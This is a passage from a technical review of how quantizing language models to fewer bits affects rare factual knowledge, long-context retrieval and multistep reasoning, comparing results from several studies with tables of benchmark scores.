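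The W4A4 results are worse, with losses of 17% to 26% on TriviaQA and 25% to 39% on NQ-Open. The NQ-Open figures are less precise because the original models answered only 144 to 224 of its 1,000 questions correctly. Even so, W4A4, the setting closest to 4-bit arithmetic, removed a substantial part of the factual knowledge in models of this size.

Some of the damage depends on the quantization method rather than the number of bits. One layer of Qwen3-4B has a width for which the standard rotation software has no matrix. The usual workaround, rotating the activations in smaller blocks, left outliers behind. Perplexity rose by 30%, and closed-book accuracy fell by an average of 32%. Sathyanarayanan and Xu built a full-width rotation for that layer that takes about the same amount of computation, and the loss on TriviaQA fell from 11.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

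### Which facts the models lost

On the 2,000 closed-book questions, each model's best 4-bit setting missed between 139 and 164 that the original model had answered correctly, and correctly answered between 44 and 58 that the original had missed. On MMLU, gains nearly matched losses. Sathyanarayanan and Xu take the imbalance as a sign that quantization removes knowledge instead of just making answers noisier. That inference is weak, because noise can easily turn a wrong answer into a right one when there are four options, as on MMLU, but rarely when the answer could be any name or date. Their other evidence, that different 4-bit settings of the same model tended to lose the same questions, is somewhat better. The overlap was 1.1 to 2.6 times what independent losses would produce.

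To test whether the lost facts were rare, the researchers counted how many of the other three original models could answer each question, because they had no count of how often each fact appeared in the training data. Each model lost between 43% and 51% of the facts that no other model knew. Of the facts that all the other models knew, three models lost only 6% to 9%, while Qwen3-1.7B, which knew the least, lost 19%. Qwen3-1.7B's 43% loss on facts no other model knew is based on just 18 questions.

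The original models may have had lower confidence in these facts, and quantization changes low-confidence answers most easily. Sathyanarayanan and Xu therefore measured each original model's confidence as the average log-probability per token that it gave to the correct answer. They sorted the questions into four groups by confidence and compared rare with common facts inside each group. The models still lost 38% to 56% of the facts that no other model got right, compared with 9% to 12% of those that all three others got right.

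They also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of losing an answer when the other factor stays the same. Each other model that knew a fact multiplied the odds of losing it by 0.46. When the number of other models that knew the fact stayed the same, the model's own confidence made almost no difference. Three other models multiply the odds by 0.46³, or about 0.10, so a fact with an even chance of being lost when no other model knows it has only about a 9% chance when all three do.

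Confidence is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference, but the confidence score was an imperfect measure. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the score was higher for the right one 70% to 75% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A better measure might explain more of the losses. Correct answers that only one small model gave are also more likely than others to be lucky guesses, and it doesn't take much disturbance to change a guessed name. The loss of 43% to 51% therefore probably overstates how much well-learned rare knowledge disappeared. Random noise of the same size also removed mainly the facts that few models knew, so their fragility does not seem specific to rounding.

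### Words that models can write but not define

Singh and colleagues measured rarity by word frequency, which does not depend on how any model performs. They tested 27 quantized models from 13 families, ranging from 0.35 billion to 14 billion weights, and used the GGUF files that people download. Their 429 test words include "pusillanimous" and "recondite". The median test word occurs about once in 4.6 million words of English text.

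For every word, each model wrote three sentences on a given topic that included the word, and separately defined the word in one sentence. The sentence test checked only that the word appeared, not that the model used it correctly. A program scored the definitions against a list of about seven acceptable synonyms or phrases per word. Two language models then graded all 98,409 definitions, with no indication of which file had produced each one. The relative losses calculated from their grades differed from those calculated from the program's scores by about 2.5 percentage points on average.

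Quantization can damage a model's knowledge of a rare word but leave it able to write fluently. At 16 bits, IBM's Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. Its Q2_K version answered that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, but still used it in a fluent sentence: "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". The table gives success rates before and after Q2_K quantization for this model and a selection of others.

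| Model | Weights (billions) | Sentences containing the word | Correct definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 60 → 71 | 68 → 54 |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 1.0 | 91 → 89 | 84 → 48 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 1.2 | 97 → 93 | 72 → 37 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 78 → 53 | 87 → 29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 96 → 92 | 89 → 77 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 94 → 59 | 91 → 52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 95 → 91 | 90 → 87 |
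| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 87 |

Every model with fewer than 2 billion weights and a Q2_K file lost between 20% and 67% of its correct definitions. The smallest model, Granite-4.0-H-350M, has no Q2_K file, but it lost 47% at 3 bits. Fifteen of the larger models lost 14% or less. Phi-4-mini lost 43%, and three others (Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3 and Phi-3.5) stopped working, losing at least 97% on both tasks. Singh and colleagues could not tell whether those three files were faulty or whether the models cannot work after such coarse rounding.

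Definitions generally survived better in larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between survival and the number of weights. In five of six families, the largest model lost less than the smallest. The size of the tokenizer's vocabulary, which determines how many pieces a rare word breaks into, was almost unrelated to the loss. The loss also depended on the source of the file, as two independently made Q2_K versions of Llama-3.2-1B lost 61% and 44% of their definitions.

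Defining a word is harder than copying it into a sentence, so quantization might damage definitions of common words too. To test this, Singh and colleagues had eleven of the models define 100 common words. LFM2-700M lost 42% of its definitions of rare words but no significant share of its definitions of common ones. The loss was larger for rare words in all eight models below 2 billion weights, and significantly larger in six. Among the rare words that LFM2-1.2B had defined correctly at 16 bits, the Q2_K version lost 51% of the rarest third and 21% of the least rare third.

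Results were much better at 4 bits. The popular Q4_K_M format caused no significant loss of definitions in any model with at least 1 billion weights. Two of the three smaller models lost 12.5% and 7.6%. Three of the larger models lost 3% to 6% with Q4_K_S, a slightly smaller 4-bit format. But the test used only 429 words, so it could easily miss a loss of one or two points.

This result for definitions also can't be assumed to hold for facts in general. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests, adding 4-bit weights to 4-bit activations raised Llama-3.2-3B's loss on TriviaQA from 10% to 24%. Their weights used a different format, and Q4_K_M takes nearly 5 bits per weight, which may account for part of the difference. The TriviaQA questions were also harder. The original models answered only 36% to 56% of them correctly but defined most of the rare words correctly, so they may have been able to degrade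 more before getting a definition wrong.

### What a rise in perplexity predicts

Perplexity is good at ranking different ways of quantizing the same model. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared 34 pairs of settings, each pair from a single model. In 33 of them (95% interval for the success rate: 85% to 100%), the setting with the higher perplexity also lost more closed-book accuracy. A test designed to measure retrieval, in which the model recalls which random token was paired with another, ranked only 27 of the 34 pairs correctly.

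Perplexity is a poor guide to how much a model has lost. Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 14.19 with 4-bit activations and rotation, and 14.98 with 6-bit activations and no rotation. The first setting lost 11.7 percentage points on TriviaQA, and the second lost 23.0. The setting with the higher perplexity did lose more, but the difference in perplexity was too small to suggest that it had lost about twice as much.

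The rare-word results show the same weakness across different models. Singh and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText-2 for nine sets of files. These are seven of the results at Q2_K:

| Model | Perplexity rise | Correct definitions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-7B | 18.0% | none |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 3.6% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 47.6% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Unsloth's file) | 93.7% | 43.6% |
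| LFM2.5-1.2B | 137.9% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 145.3% | 66.6% |

Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.0-H-1B had almost the same rise in perplexity, but Granite lost twelve times as large a share of its definitions. Granite's perplexity rise was still slightly larger, and across all nine sets the rank correlation between perplexity rise and definitions lost is 0.96. Within the Qwen2.5 family, however, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had a smaller rise than the 7-billion-parameter model but lost far more definitions.

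Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.0-H-1B come from different families, and Qwen2.5-7B has more than seven times as many weights. Their similar rises in perplexity therefore show that no single rise marks a safe limit for every model. Few people would consider a 45% rise harmless, so these results do not show that perplexity fails to reflect the damage. The closed-book results are stronger evidence of hidden loss, because many users would accept a perplexity rise of 6% or 10%.

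### Studies in which popular facts lost more

Two other studies found the opposite pattern. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested three models with 8 to 9 billion weights on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions. They split the questions into three equal groups by the popularity of each question's subject, measured in Wikipedia page views. For each group, they divided the compressed model's accuracy by the original's.

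The tests covered 105 combinations of model and compression setting. In 104 of them, the model kept a larger share of its original accuracy on questions about the least popular subjects than on questions about the most popular ones. Nearly all the models that still worked were still most accurate on the most popular subjects. The pattern was weaker on a second benchmark, Head-to-Tail, which covers films, books, academic publications and general knowledge. On that benchmark, models kept a larger share of their accuracy on the least popular group in 82 of the 105 combinations.

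Of the 105 combinations, 36 used quantization and 69 used pruning, and the largest differences came from pruning. With three common 4-bit quantization methods (GPTQ, AWQ and OmniQuant), every popularity group on PopQA kept a share of its accuracy within 5.3 percentage points of the model's overall share. The study therefore shows a small difference between popular and rare facts for ordinary 4-bit weights.

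Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) mainly studied long inputs in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, but they also had five models with 7 to 72 billion weights write short biographies of 100 subjects. The subjects ranged from very rarely to very frequently mentioned on Wikipedia. An automatic system extracted the factual claims from each biography, searched Google for evidence and scored how many claims it could support.

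Scores barely changed at 8 bits. At 4 bits they fell by 1.3 points with AWQ, 1.9 with GPTQ and 2.1 with NF4, and only the NF4 drop was statistically significant. The largest drops, of up to 3.7 points, were for very frequent subjects. Most of the decline at 4 bits came from replies with no checkable claim, which score zero. Llama-3.1-70B produced such replies for 29% of subjects at 16 bits and 52% with NF4. A model may still encode the facts when it outputs a refusal instead of a biography, so these scores are weak evidence about which knowledge quantization removed.

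### Why the results point in different directions

Mekala and colleagues suggest that biography scores for rarer subjects fell less because they were already low, and this floor effect probably explains much of the result. They report the drops in points, but a score that falls by fewer points can still lose a larger share of its original value. Suppose that the score for famous subjects fell from 50 to 46.3, and the score for obscure ones from 10 to 8.5. The famous subjects' score would fall by more points (3.7 against 1.5), but the obscure subjects' score would fall by a larger percentage (15% against 7%).

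Counting only what the original model got right avoids this problem. Sathyanarayanan and Xu did this. Singh and colleagues did too, and found that loss rose with rarity in six of seven small models. When Singh and colleagues included words that the models had never known, the trend was in the same direction in five of the seven and was significant in only two.

A simple floor effect does not explain the PopQA result, because Wu and colleagues had already divided by the original model's accuracy. When they counted only the questions that the original model answered correctly, popular facts still had the higher loss rate in 93 of 105 combinations on PopQA, but in only 48 of 105 on Head-to-Tail. Low original accuracy also did not protect facts of middling popularity. The least popular and middle groups both started with far lower accuracy than the popular group. After the AQLM method rounded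 Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits, the share of original accuracy that remained was 22.0 points above the overall figure for the least popular group, but 15.3 points below it for the middle group.

Guessing may account for part of the difference. PopQA has only 16 types of question, and some, such as those about a person's occupation or a place's country, have a few common answers. A model that has never encountered a person can guess "politician", or infer a country from a name. Compression may preserve these guesses, which need no rare knowledge, but not a lucky guess at one particular name. Wu and colleagues do not subtract correct guesses of the common answers from the scores.

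In an invented example, correct guesses add 8 percentage points to the score in every group. The original model scores 48% on popular subjects, with 40 points from knowledge, and 12% on obscure subjects, with 4 points from knowledge. Compression removes 20% of the popular knowledge and 40% of the obscure knowledge. The popular score falls to 40%, which is 83% of the original, and the obscure score falls to 10.4%, which is 87%. Obscure facts therefore seem to have survived better, although the model lost twice as large a share of them. No one has measured how many correct PopQA answers are guesses of this kind, so this explanation is possible but not established.

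The studies also define rarity differently. Page views measure the popularity of a subject, but a question about a famous person can concern an obscure fact. Questions about obscure subjects can also be easy, which tends to hide the loss of rare facts. Counting how many models answer a question correctly comes closer to measuring the rarity of the fact itself, but it makes lucky guesses look like rare knowledge and so tends to exaggerate the loss. Word frequency avoids both problems but applies only to vocabulary.

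Singh and colleagues propose that model size reconciles their findings with those of Wu and colleagues. They found that no model with 7 billion weights or more lost over 9% of its rare definitions, even at Q2_K. Larger models would be damaged less overall, leaving less room for a difference between rare and popular facts. Size could therefore explain why the difference was small at 4 bits, but not why quantization damaged popular facts more than rare ones.

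Larger models can lose facts too. With 4-bit GPTQ weights, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answered 22% of the PopQA questions that it had got right before quantization. This figure does not subtract questions that it newly got right. Its median confidence in the new wrong answers was between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how popular the subject was, so a user would often have no warning. Singh and colleagues also describe a test by Wang and colleagues (2026), which found only modest losses of factual recall in models of 7 to 14 billion weights. The 4-bit versions were not consistently worse than the 8-bit ones, and losses were larger where the original model had been less reliable.

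Tests on still larger models give modest support to the view that compression harms rare knowledge more than common knowledge. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 7 to 70 billion weights on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions in many academic subjects, and the Chinese part of RoleEval, which asks about particular people and fictional characters. In most combinations of model and compression method, the compressed models kept a larger share of their C-Eval score than of their RoleEval score. The gap was modest with 4-bit weights and wider with pruning. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests also differ in subject and difficulty.

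## Tests with long inputs

Unlike closed-book questions, long-input tests supply the answer in the prompt, but surround it with thousands of irrelevant tokens. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests, 4-bit models lost little when a short passage in the prompt contained the answer, but they may lose more when the passage is long. Perplexity doesn't show whether they do, because researchers usually measure it on short texts. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (Swain, Han and colleagues, 2026) and *KVLinC* (Saxena and Roy, 2025) both use stretches of about 2,000 tokens, a few pages of text. Many models accept 128,000 tokens, enough for a novel.

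### Why long inputs may be harder

A model finds things in its input through attention. For the token it is processing, it computes a query vector q and compares it with the key vector k of every earlier token. Token i then receives the weight

weight of token i = exp(q·kᵢ ÷ √d) ÷ sum over all tokens j of exp(q·kⱼ ÷ √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The model uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors. Each additional token adds a term to the sum, so in a longer input the right token needs a larger lead to get the same weight.

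Suppose the right token scores 10 points above every other token. It receives 85% of the attention weight among 4,000 other tokens, but only 15% among 128,000. If rounding errors in the keys reduce its lead to 9 points, its weight falls to 67% in the short input, a loss of about a fifth, and to 6% in the long one, a loss of about three-fifths. A long input also has more wrong tokens, so a large error is more likely to raise the score of one of them. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of 4,000 is typically about 3.6 standard deviations, and the largest of 128,000 about 4.4.

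Real models spread the work over many layers and can learn to separate scores more sharply, so this arithmetic can't predict how much accuracy they lose. Some direct evidence suggests that errors in keys matter most. In *D-Quant*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the exponential amplifies errors in keys, while errors in values only enter the average afterwards. With the total number of bits fixed, their quantized Qwen3-8B did better on 128,000-token inputs when keys got somewhat more bits than values, but worse again when values got too few.

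Saxena and Roy measured how much a 2-bit cache distorts the attention weights in each layer, and found that correcting the early layers helped more. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, their correction improved perplexity by 10.6% when applied to the first 14 layers and by 4.3% when applied to the last 14. They state that errors accumulate as the input grows, but they tested retrieval only at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. From the shorter length to the longer, the drop in retrieval score under a common 2-bit method grew by two or three points in two models and shrank slightly in a third.

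Most models mark a token's position by rotating its query and key through angles proportional to the position, a scheme called RoPE. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in these rotations may accumulate over a long input, but they did not test this. Such errors can't fully explain the losses on long inputs in formats that round only the weights, because those formats keep the rotations at the original model's precision.

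Developers often rescale a model's position codes so that it can read inputs longer than those it trained on. In *Q-ROAR*, Qiao and Huang describe how this rescaling can add noise to a quantized model's attention scores, with the amount of noise varying by position. Mekala and colleagues rescaled their Qwen models in this way for inputs above 32,000 tokens, yet the two larger ones generally withstood quantization better than the Llama models. Rescaling is therefore unlikely to explain most of the losses they found.

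### Retrieval from up to 128,000 tokens

The basic retrieval test is called a needle in a haystack. The tester hides a fact, such as a number assigned to a keyword, in a long irrelevant text and asks the model for it. RULER, a benchmark from Nvidia, adds harder versions of this test, as well as following chains of references, combining information and answering questions. Red Hat's *How well do quantized models handle long context tasks* notes that many models score almost perfectly on simple needle tests but do much worse on RULER as the input grows.

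Kurtic and colleagues included RULER in their large evaluation of Llama 3.1 and reported a negligible loss, but they averaged over input lengths. Mekala and colleagues separated the lengths. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion, each at 16 bits and in five quantized formats. Their roughly 9,700 examples comprise:

- 900 from RULER, in which the model finds one value among distractors, finds a 32-character code, or finds several values for one keyword
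- 7,800 from ONERULER, a version in 26 languages, where the text contains either one needle or only distractors that the model must reject
- 723 pairs of claims about books, from a reasoning test called NoCha
- 250 writing tasks, made up of biographies and short stories

Averaged over all models and tasks, both 8-bit formats lost less than one percentage point. The paper reports losses of 0.2 and 0.8 points but is inconsistent about which format had which loss. The 4-bit losses were 1.8 points for AWQ, 2.7 for GPTQ and 6.9 for NF4.

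These averages don't show how the loss depends on input length. The next table gives RULER accuracy in percent for a typical model and task. The figures are calculated from the regression that Mekala and colleagues fitted to their 27,000 RULER answers, so they differ somewhat from plain averages.

| Format | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 99.6 | 77.9 | 60.2 |
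| GPTQ, W8A16 | 99.2 | 77.7 | 58.7 |
| FP8, W8A8 | 98.4 | 77.0 | 54.7 |
| AWQ, W4A16 | 99.2 | 76.9 | 52.4 |
| GPTQ, W4A16 | 98.3 | 71.5 | 45.9 |
| NF4, W4A16 | 99.2 | 63.6 | 32.4 |

At 8,000 tokens, every format scores within about a point of the original. At 128,000 tokens, all three 4-bit formats are significantly worse than the original, but neither 8-bit format is. NF4 loses almost half of the original's accuracy at that length, while AWQ, also a 4-bit format, loses about an eighth. An average that includes short inputs therefore understates the loss on long ones.

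The original model also gets much worse as the input grows. At 128,000 tokens, it probably answers many more questions by a narrow margin, and rounding errors easily change those answers. Some of the extra loss may therefore come from general difficulty rather than from length itself. But difficulty alone doesn't explain all the results. NF4 did the most damage on the easiest of the three RULER tasks, and Mekala and colleagues found no consistent link between a task's difficulty and the loss.

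### The Llama collapse under NF4

The largest loss was on ONERULER at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, where NF4 cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 59 points. Qwen2.5 72B, which is nearly the same size, gained 0.6 points with NF4. Results could also differ between tests of the same model. NF4 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on RULER by 30.7 points, but on ONERULER that model did better with NF4 than with any other format.

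A collapse this large may not be due to low precision alone. Kübler and colleagues traced most of a 39-point loss in a 4-bit Llama 3.3 70B to a software bug, and Mekala and colleagues ran their models on only one engine, so they could not rule out a similar fault. Llama 3.1 70B may also be unusually hard to round, because the standard GPTQ recipe noticeably damaged it even at 8 bits, until the researchers switched to a version that first reduces outliers. The ONERULER score combines finding a needle with recognising that there is none, so one cannot tell from it whether the model picked wrong needles or wrongly reported that there were none.

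Why the conversion failed matters little to someone who wants to run this particular model, because NF4 is the default 4-bit format in some popular software, but it matters a lot for estimates of how many bits intelligence needs. Qwen2.5 72B shows that a network can still do this kind of retrieval with 4-bit weights, and one failed conversion of another model does not refute that.

### Reasoning over whole books

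NoCha is the hardest of the long-input tests. The model reads a book of up to 128,000 tokens and judges two nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false. It gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. The unquantized models averaged only about 30%, and the average losses after quantization were small. The paper found no significant difference between any quantized format and the unquantized models.

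This is weak evidence that quantization preserves reasoning over long texts. A model that fell from 30% to 25% would lose only five points, but it would then be scoring at chance. Some drops were also larger than the averages over models. On books above 75,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 72B lost 12% with AWQ and 14% with GPTQ at 4 bits, and Llama 3.1 70B lost 13% with 8-bit GPTQ. Scores can also fall below 25%, because a model that calls every claim false gets no pair right, and all the models tended to answer "false". A small change in that tendency could change the score even if reasoning ability stayed the same.

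In the story-writing test, too, methods with fewer bits did not always score worse. GPT-4o checked how many of up to 39 instructions each story followed. AWQ and 4-bit GPTQ scored slightly above the originals, while FP8 fell by 1.8 points and NF4 by 1.0. But the stories became less coherent, mostly in the smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B lost about 10% on a measure of coherence, not counting FP8, and Qwen2.5 7B lost 6.8%, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.7%.

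### Rounding the KV cache

Every format Mekala and colleagues tested leaves the KV cache at higher precision. Rounding the cache is a more direct test of long inputs because it changes the keys and values that attention uses. Developers also have the most to gain from rounding the cache. Swain and colleagues put the cache of a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model at 43 GB for 128,000 tokens, and their method reduces it to 8.5 GB.

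Naive rounding, which does nothing about outliers, can fail badly at 4 bits even without a long input. Swain and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity from 9.6 to over 100 on texts of about 2,000 tokens. Their own method, at 4.99 bits, came within 0.02 of the original model's perplexity. The loss from naive rounding isn't hidden, since anyone who measured perplexity would have noticed it.

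Models differ mainly because of outliers. In some layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the largest keys are more than 250 times the median, and naive 4-bit rounding raised perplexity from 7.6 to over 17,000. The same rounding added only about 0.5 to the perplexity of Llama-3-8B. Swain and colleagues repaired most of the damage to Qwen2.5-7B by combining two steps, neither of which was sufficient alone. They stored the largest 3% or so of the cache at 16 bits and encoded the rest by direction and length, which brought perplexity down to 9.7 at an average of 4.42 bits.

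Su and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison by length. They tested several methods at about 2.2 bits per number on RULER, with 100 examples per task at each length. KIVI gives each coordinate of the keys its own scale, so that an outlier in one coordinate does not coarsen the rest, and QuaRot rotates keys and values before rounding. These are some of the scores in percent:

| Cache | Qwen3-8B, 4K tokens | Qwen3-8B, 32K | Qwen3-8B, 128K | Llama-3.1-8B, 4K | Llama-3.1-8B, 32K | Llama-3.1-8B, 128K |
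|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 94.7 | 91.3 | 72.1 | 95.7 | 89.5 | 76.4 |
| KIVI | 84.2 | 69.4 | 33.8 | 87.2 | 75.4 | 51.9 |
| QuaRot | 90.7 | 84.6 | 56.5 | 80.7 | 65.5 | 38.2 |
| TurboQuant | 76.3 | 65.3 | 21.2 | 90.5 | 77.8 | 53.8 |
| OScaR | 89.6 | 83.1 | 57.1 | 94.0 | 85.4 | 66.2 |
| D-Quant | 93.8 | 92.1 | 70.9 | 95.6 | 89.1 | 74.7 |

With KIVI, Qwen3-8B keeps 89% of its original score at 4,000 tokens but only 47% at 128,000. With D-Quant, it keeps 99% and 98%. The ranking of the other methods depends on the model. QuaRot beats TurboQuant by a wide margin on Qwen3-8B but loses to it by a similarly clear margin on Llama. Su and colleagues designed D-Quant, so they may have tuned it more carefully than the other methods, but those methods also differ from one another by up to 36 points at nearly the same bit width.

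D-Quant does better partly because it transforms the numbers before rounding them. When Su and colleagues rounded the raw keys of Qwen3-8B to eight levels, the normalised squared error was 181%. With the same eight levels, rotating the keys first reduced the error to 2.45%, and also subtracting each coordinate's average reduced it to 0.48%. D-Quant then gives common levels short codes and rare ones long codes. An ordinary 2-bit code allows four levels, but D-Quant fits eight levels for keys and six for values into an average of 2.26 bits.

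Published bit widths for such caches also depend on input length, because most methods keep some tokens at 16 bits. *Output-Aware Rotation for INT2 KV-Cache Quantization* (2026) keeps the first 64 tokens and the latest 256 at 16 bits, and reports an average of 2.32 bits at 64,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, the same design would average about 3.3 bits. Short tests therefore favor a "2-bit" cache, because it keeps a larger share of their tokens at 16 bits.

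### When long-context benchmarks disagree

A benchmark with long inputs can still miss a loss of retrieval ability. LongBench uses more natural tasks than RULER, such as summarising documents, answering questions about them and completing code. With KIVI, Llama-3.1-8B's average on one version of LongBench fell from 42.5 to 42.3, while its average on RULER fell from 89.7 to 74.4. Gains on some LongBench tasks offset some of the losses on others. The code score fell by 5.2 points, but the score on questions about several documents rose by 6.5.

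Saxena and Roy found a similar gap at 2 bits. Qwen-2.5-3B fell from 90.3 to 49.5 on RULER at 4,000 tokens, but only from 31.4 to 28.0 on LongBench. This is probably because RULER usually requires an exact string that appears once, while LongBench documents often contain several clues to an answer and many of its tasks give partial credit. Perplexity rose by about a fifth in the base version of the same model, so it reflected damage that was mostly not visible in the LongBench score.

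Perplexity can still be too insensitive to choose between methods. *KV-COBRA* (2026) compares allocating bits to minimise squared error with allocating them to minimise KL divergence, and finds that RULER separates the two far more clearly than perplexity does. With 2-bit keys and unrounded values, the KL version stayed within 0.7 to 3.6 points of full precision on RULER at 4,000 tokens.

RULER can also miss losses. In *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026), an 8-billion-weight model with a 4-bit cache scored at least 96.5% on RULER's task of finding several values at every length from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, but its LongBench average fell by 4.2 points. The RULER task tests only whether a model can find marked strings, which is one of the things a model does with a long text.

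### Newer models

Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and there is less evidence on newer ones. *SAW-INT4* (2026) reports that naive 4-bit rounding of the cache reduced Qwen3-4B's scores to almost zero, and that rotation recovered most of the loss. GLM-4.7, a newer model, averaged 77.2 with the same naive rounding and 77.9 without it. These are not RULER scores, so they are weak evidence about retrieval from very long inputs, but they show that naive rounding does not always cause a large loss.

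*UltraQuant* (2026) tests a more careful 4-bit cache. The 2026 model MiniMax-M2.5 lost 6.95 points on RULER, the largest drop in the paper's additional accuracy tests. All the other results were within two points of full precision, including a Qwen model that scored 99.38% on RULER with both the 4-bit and full-precision caches. Careful 4-bit caches therefore still work well on most newer models, though not equally well on all. None of these results shows whether naive rounding fails more on 2026 models as inputs get longer.

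The cache results concern storage more than arithmetic. Saxena and Roy's system, for instance, converts the 2-bit numbers back to higher precision before computing attention. Even for storage, there is no single number of bits below which long-context ability fails. Naive 4-bit rounding of the cache ruined Qwen3-8B's perplexity on texts of only about 2,000 tokens, but with D-Quant at 1.96 bits the same model kept 94% of its RULER score at 128,000 tokens.

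## Tests of multistep reasoning and tool use

Solving a competition problem or repairing software can take hundreds of steps, most of which build on earlier ones, whereas finding a fact in a long text takes one correct answer. If quantization makes each step slightly less reliable, the errors could compound, and a multiple-choice benchmark would barely show the effect.

### How small errors compound

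Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any error is fatal. The chance of finishing is then pⁿ. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) gives the general form, a product of each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. For a chain of 1,000 steps:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37%

0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ = 13.5%

A model that gets 99.8% of steps right finishes little more than a third as many 1,000-step chains as one that gets 99.9% right. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps, and each would have to answer about 12,000 questions before the difference reached two standard errors.

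This argument is weak because it assumes that no error is ever repaired. If both models notice and fix nine errors in ten, their chances of finishing rise to about 90% and 82%. Many steps may also matter little. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and Bei, 2025) puts the share of tokens that really depend on distant context at roughly 5% to 10%. If only 100 of the 1,000 steps can ruin the result, the chances are again about 90% and 82%.

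Errors can also do more harm than the formula assumes, because a model reads its own earlier output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers planted errors in a model's record of earlier turns and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, even in larger models. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect. The effect of a small loss in accuracy per step therefore has to be measured on whole tasks.

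### Reasoning models at 8, 4 and 3 bits

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested seven reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Six were "distilled" models, which had learned to imitate the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The seventh, QwQ-32B, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

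The tests included three sets of mathematics problems. GSM8K is the easiest, MATH-500 is harder, and AIME-120 has 120 problems from a demanding American competition. The other two tests were graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). The next table gives the change in average score, in percentage points, for the distilled Qwen models. Each figure is for the rounding method that did best in that case.

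| What was rounded | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations and cache to 8 bits | +0.96 | +0.88 | +1.03 | +0.64 |
| Weights to 4 bits | −1.36 | +0.57 | −1.59 | −0.82 |
| Cache to 4 bits | −1.30 | −1.71 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| Weights to 3 bits | −10.65 | −4.46 | −2.79 | −3.23 |
| Weights, activations and cache to 4 bits | −10.33 | −10.36 | −4.46 | −2.33 |

Liu and colleagues call a setting lossless if the score drops by no more than 1%, and they apply the word to both W8A8 and W4A16. The word fits the 8-bit results, but with 4-bit weights, two of the four models here lost more than a point even with the better method. The paper's other term, "nearly lossless", is more accurate for that setting. Choosing the best method after seeing the scores also slightly inflates the results in every row.

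The last row comes closest to 4-bit arithmetic, and the loss there depends heavily on the method. The 32-billion-weight model lost 2.33 points with FlatQuant, which learns a transformation that evens out weights and activations before rounding. It lost 12.19 points with MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale.

Losses grew with the difficulty of the problems. These are the changes with FlatQuant when weights, activations and cache all had 4 bits:

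| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −0.60 | −11.80 | −20.00 |
| 14B | −0.46 | −1.20 | −8.33 |
| 32B | 0 | −1.40 | −4.17 |

The largest model lost 4.17 points on AIME-120, which is only five problems and could easily be chance. But the order is the same in all three models, and the smallest one lost 24 problems. That model also has unusually large outliers in its keys and values, so 4-bit arithmetic probably harms other networks less. Tests of school mathematics alone would have shown almost no damage in these models.

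Compounding errors would produce this pattern, since harder problems need longer chains of steps. The same pattern would appear if harder problems contained more narrow decisions, which rounding changes most easily. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) warns against reading a mechanism into such curves. Until researchers compare long tasks with matched short ones, falling success on long tasks is evidence of how a system will perform in use, but not of why it fails.

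With 3-bit weights, QwQ-32B's AIME-120 score fell by 15 points, while the score of the distilled model of the same size fell by 10. Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which was used to train QwQ-32B, produces more specialised and more fragile skills. Comparing one model of each kind can't establish this, but the question matters because reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training reasoning models.

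### Longer chains of reasoning

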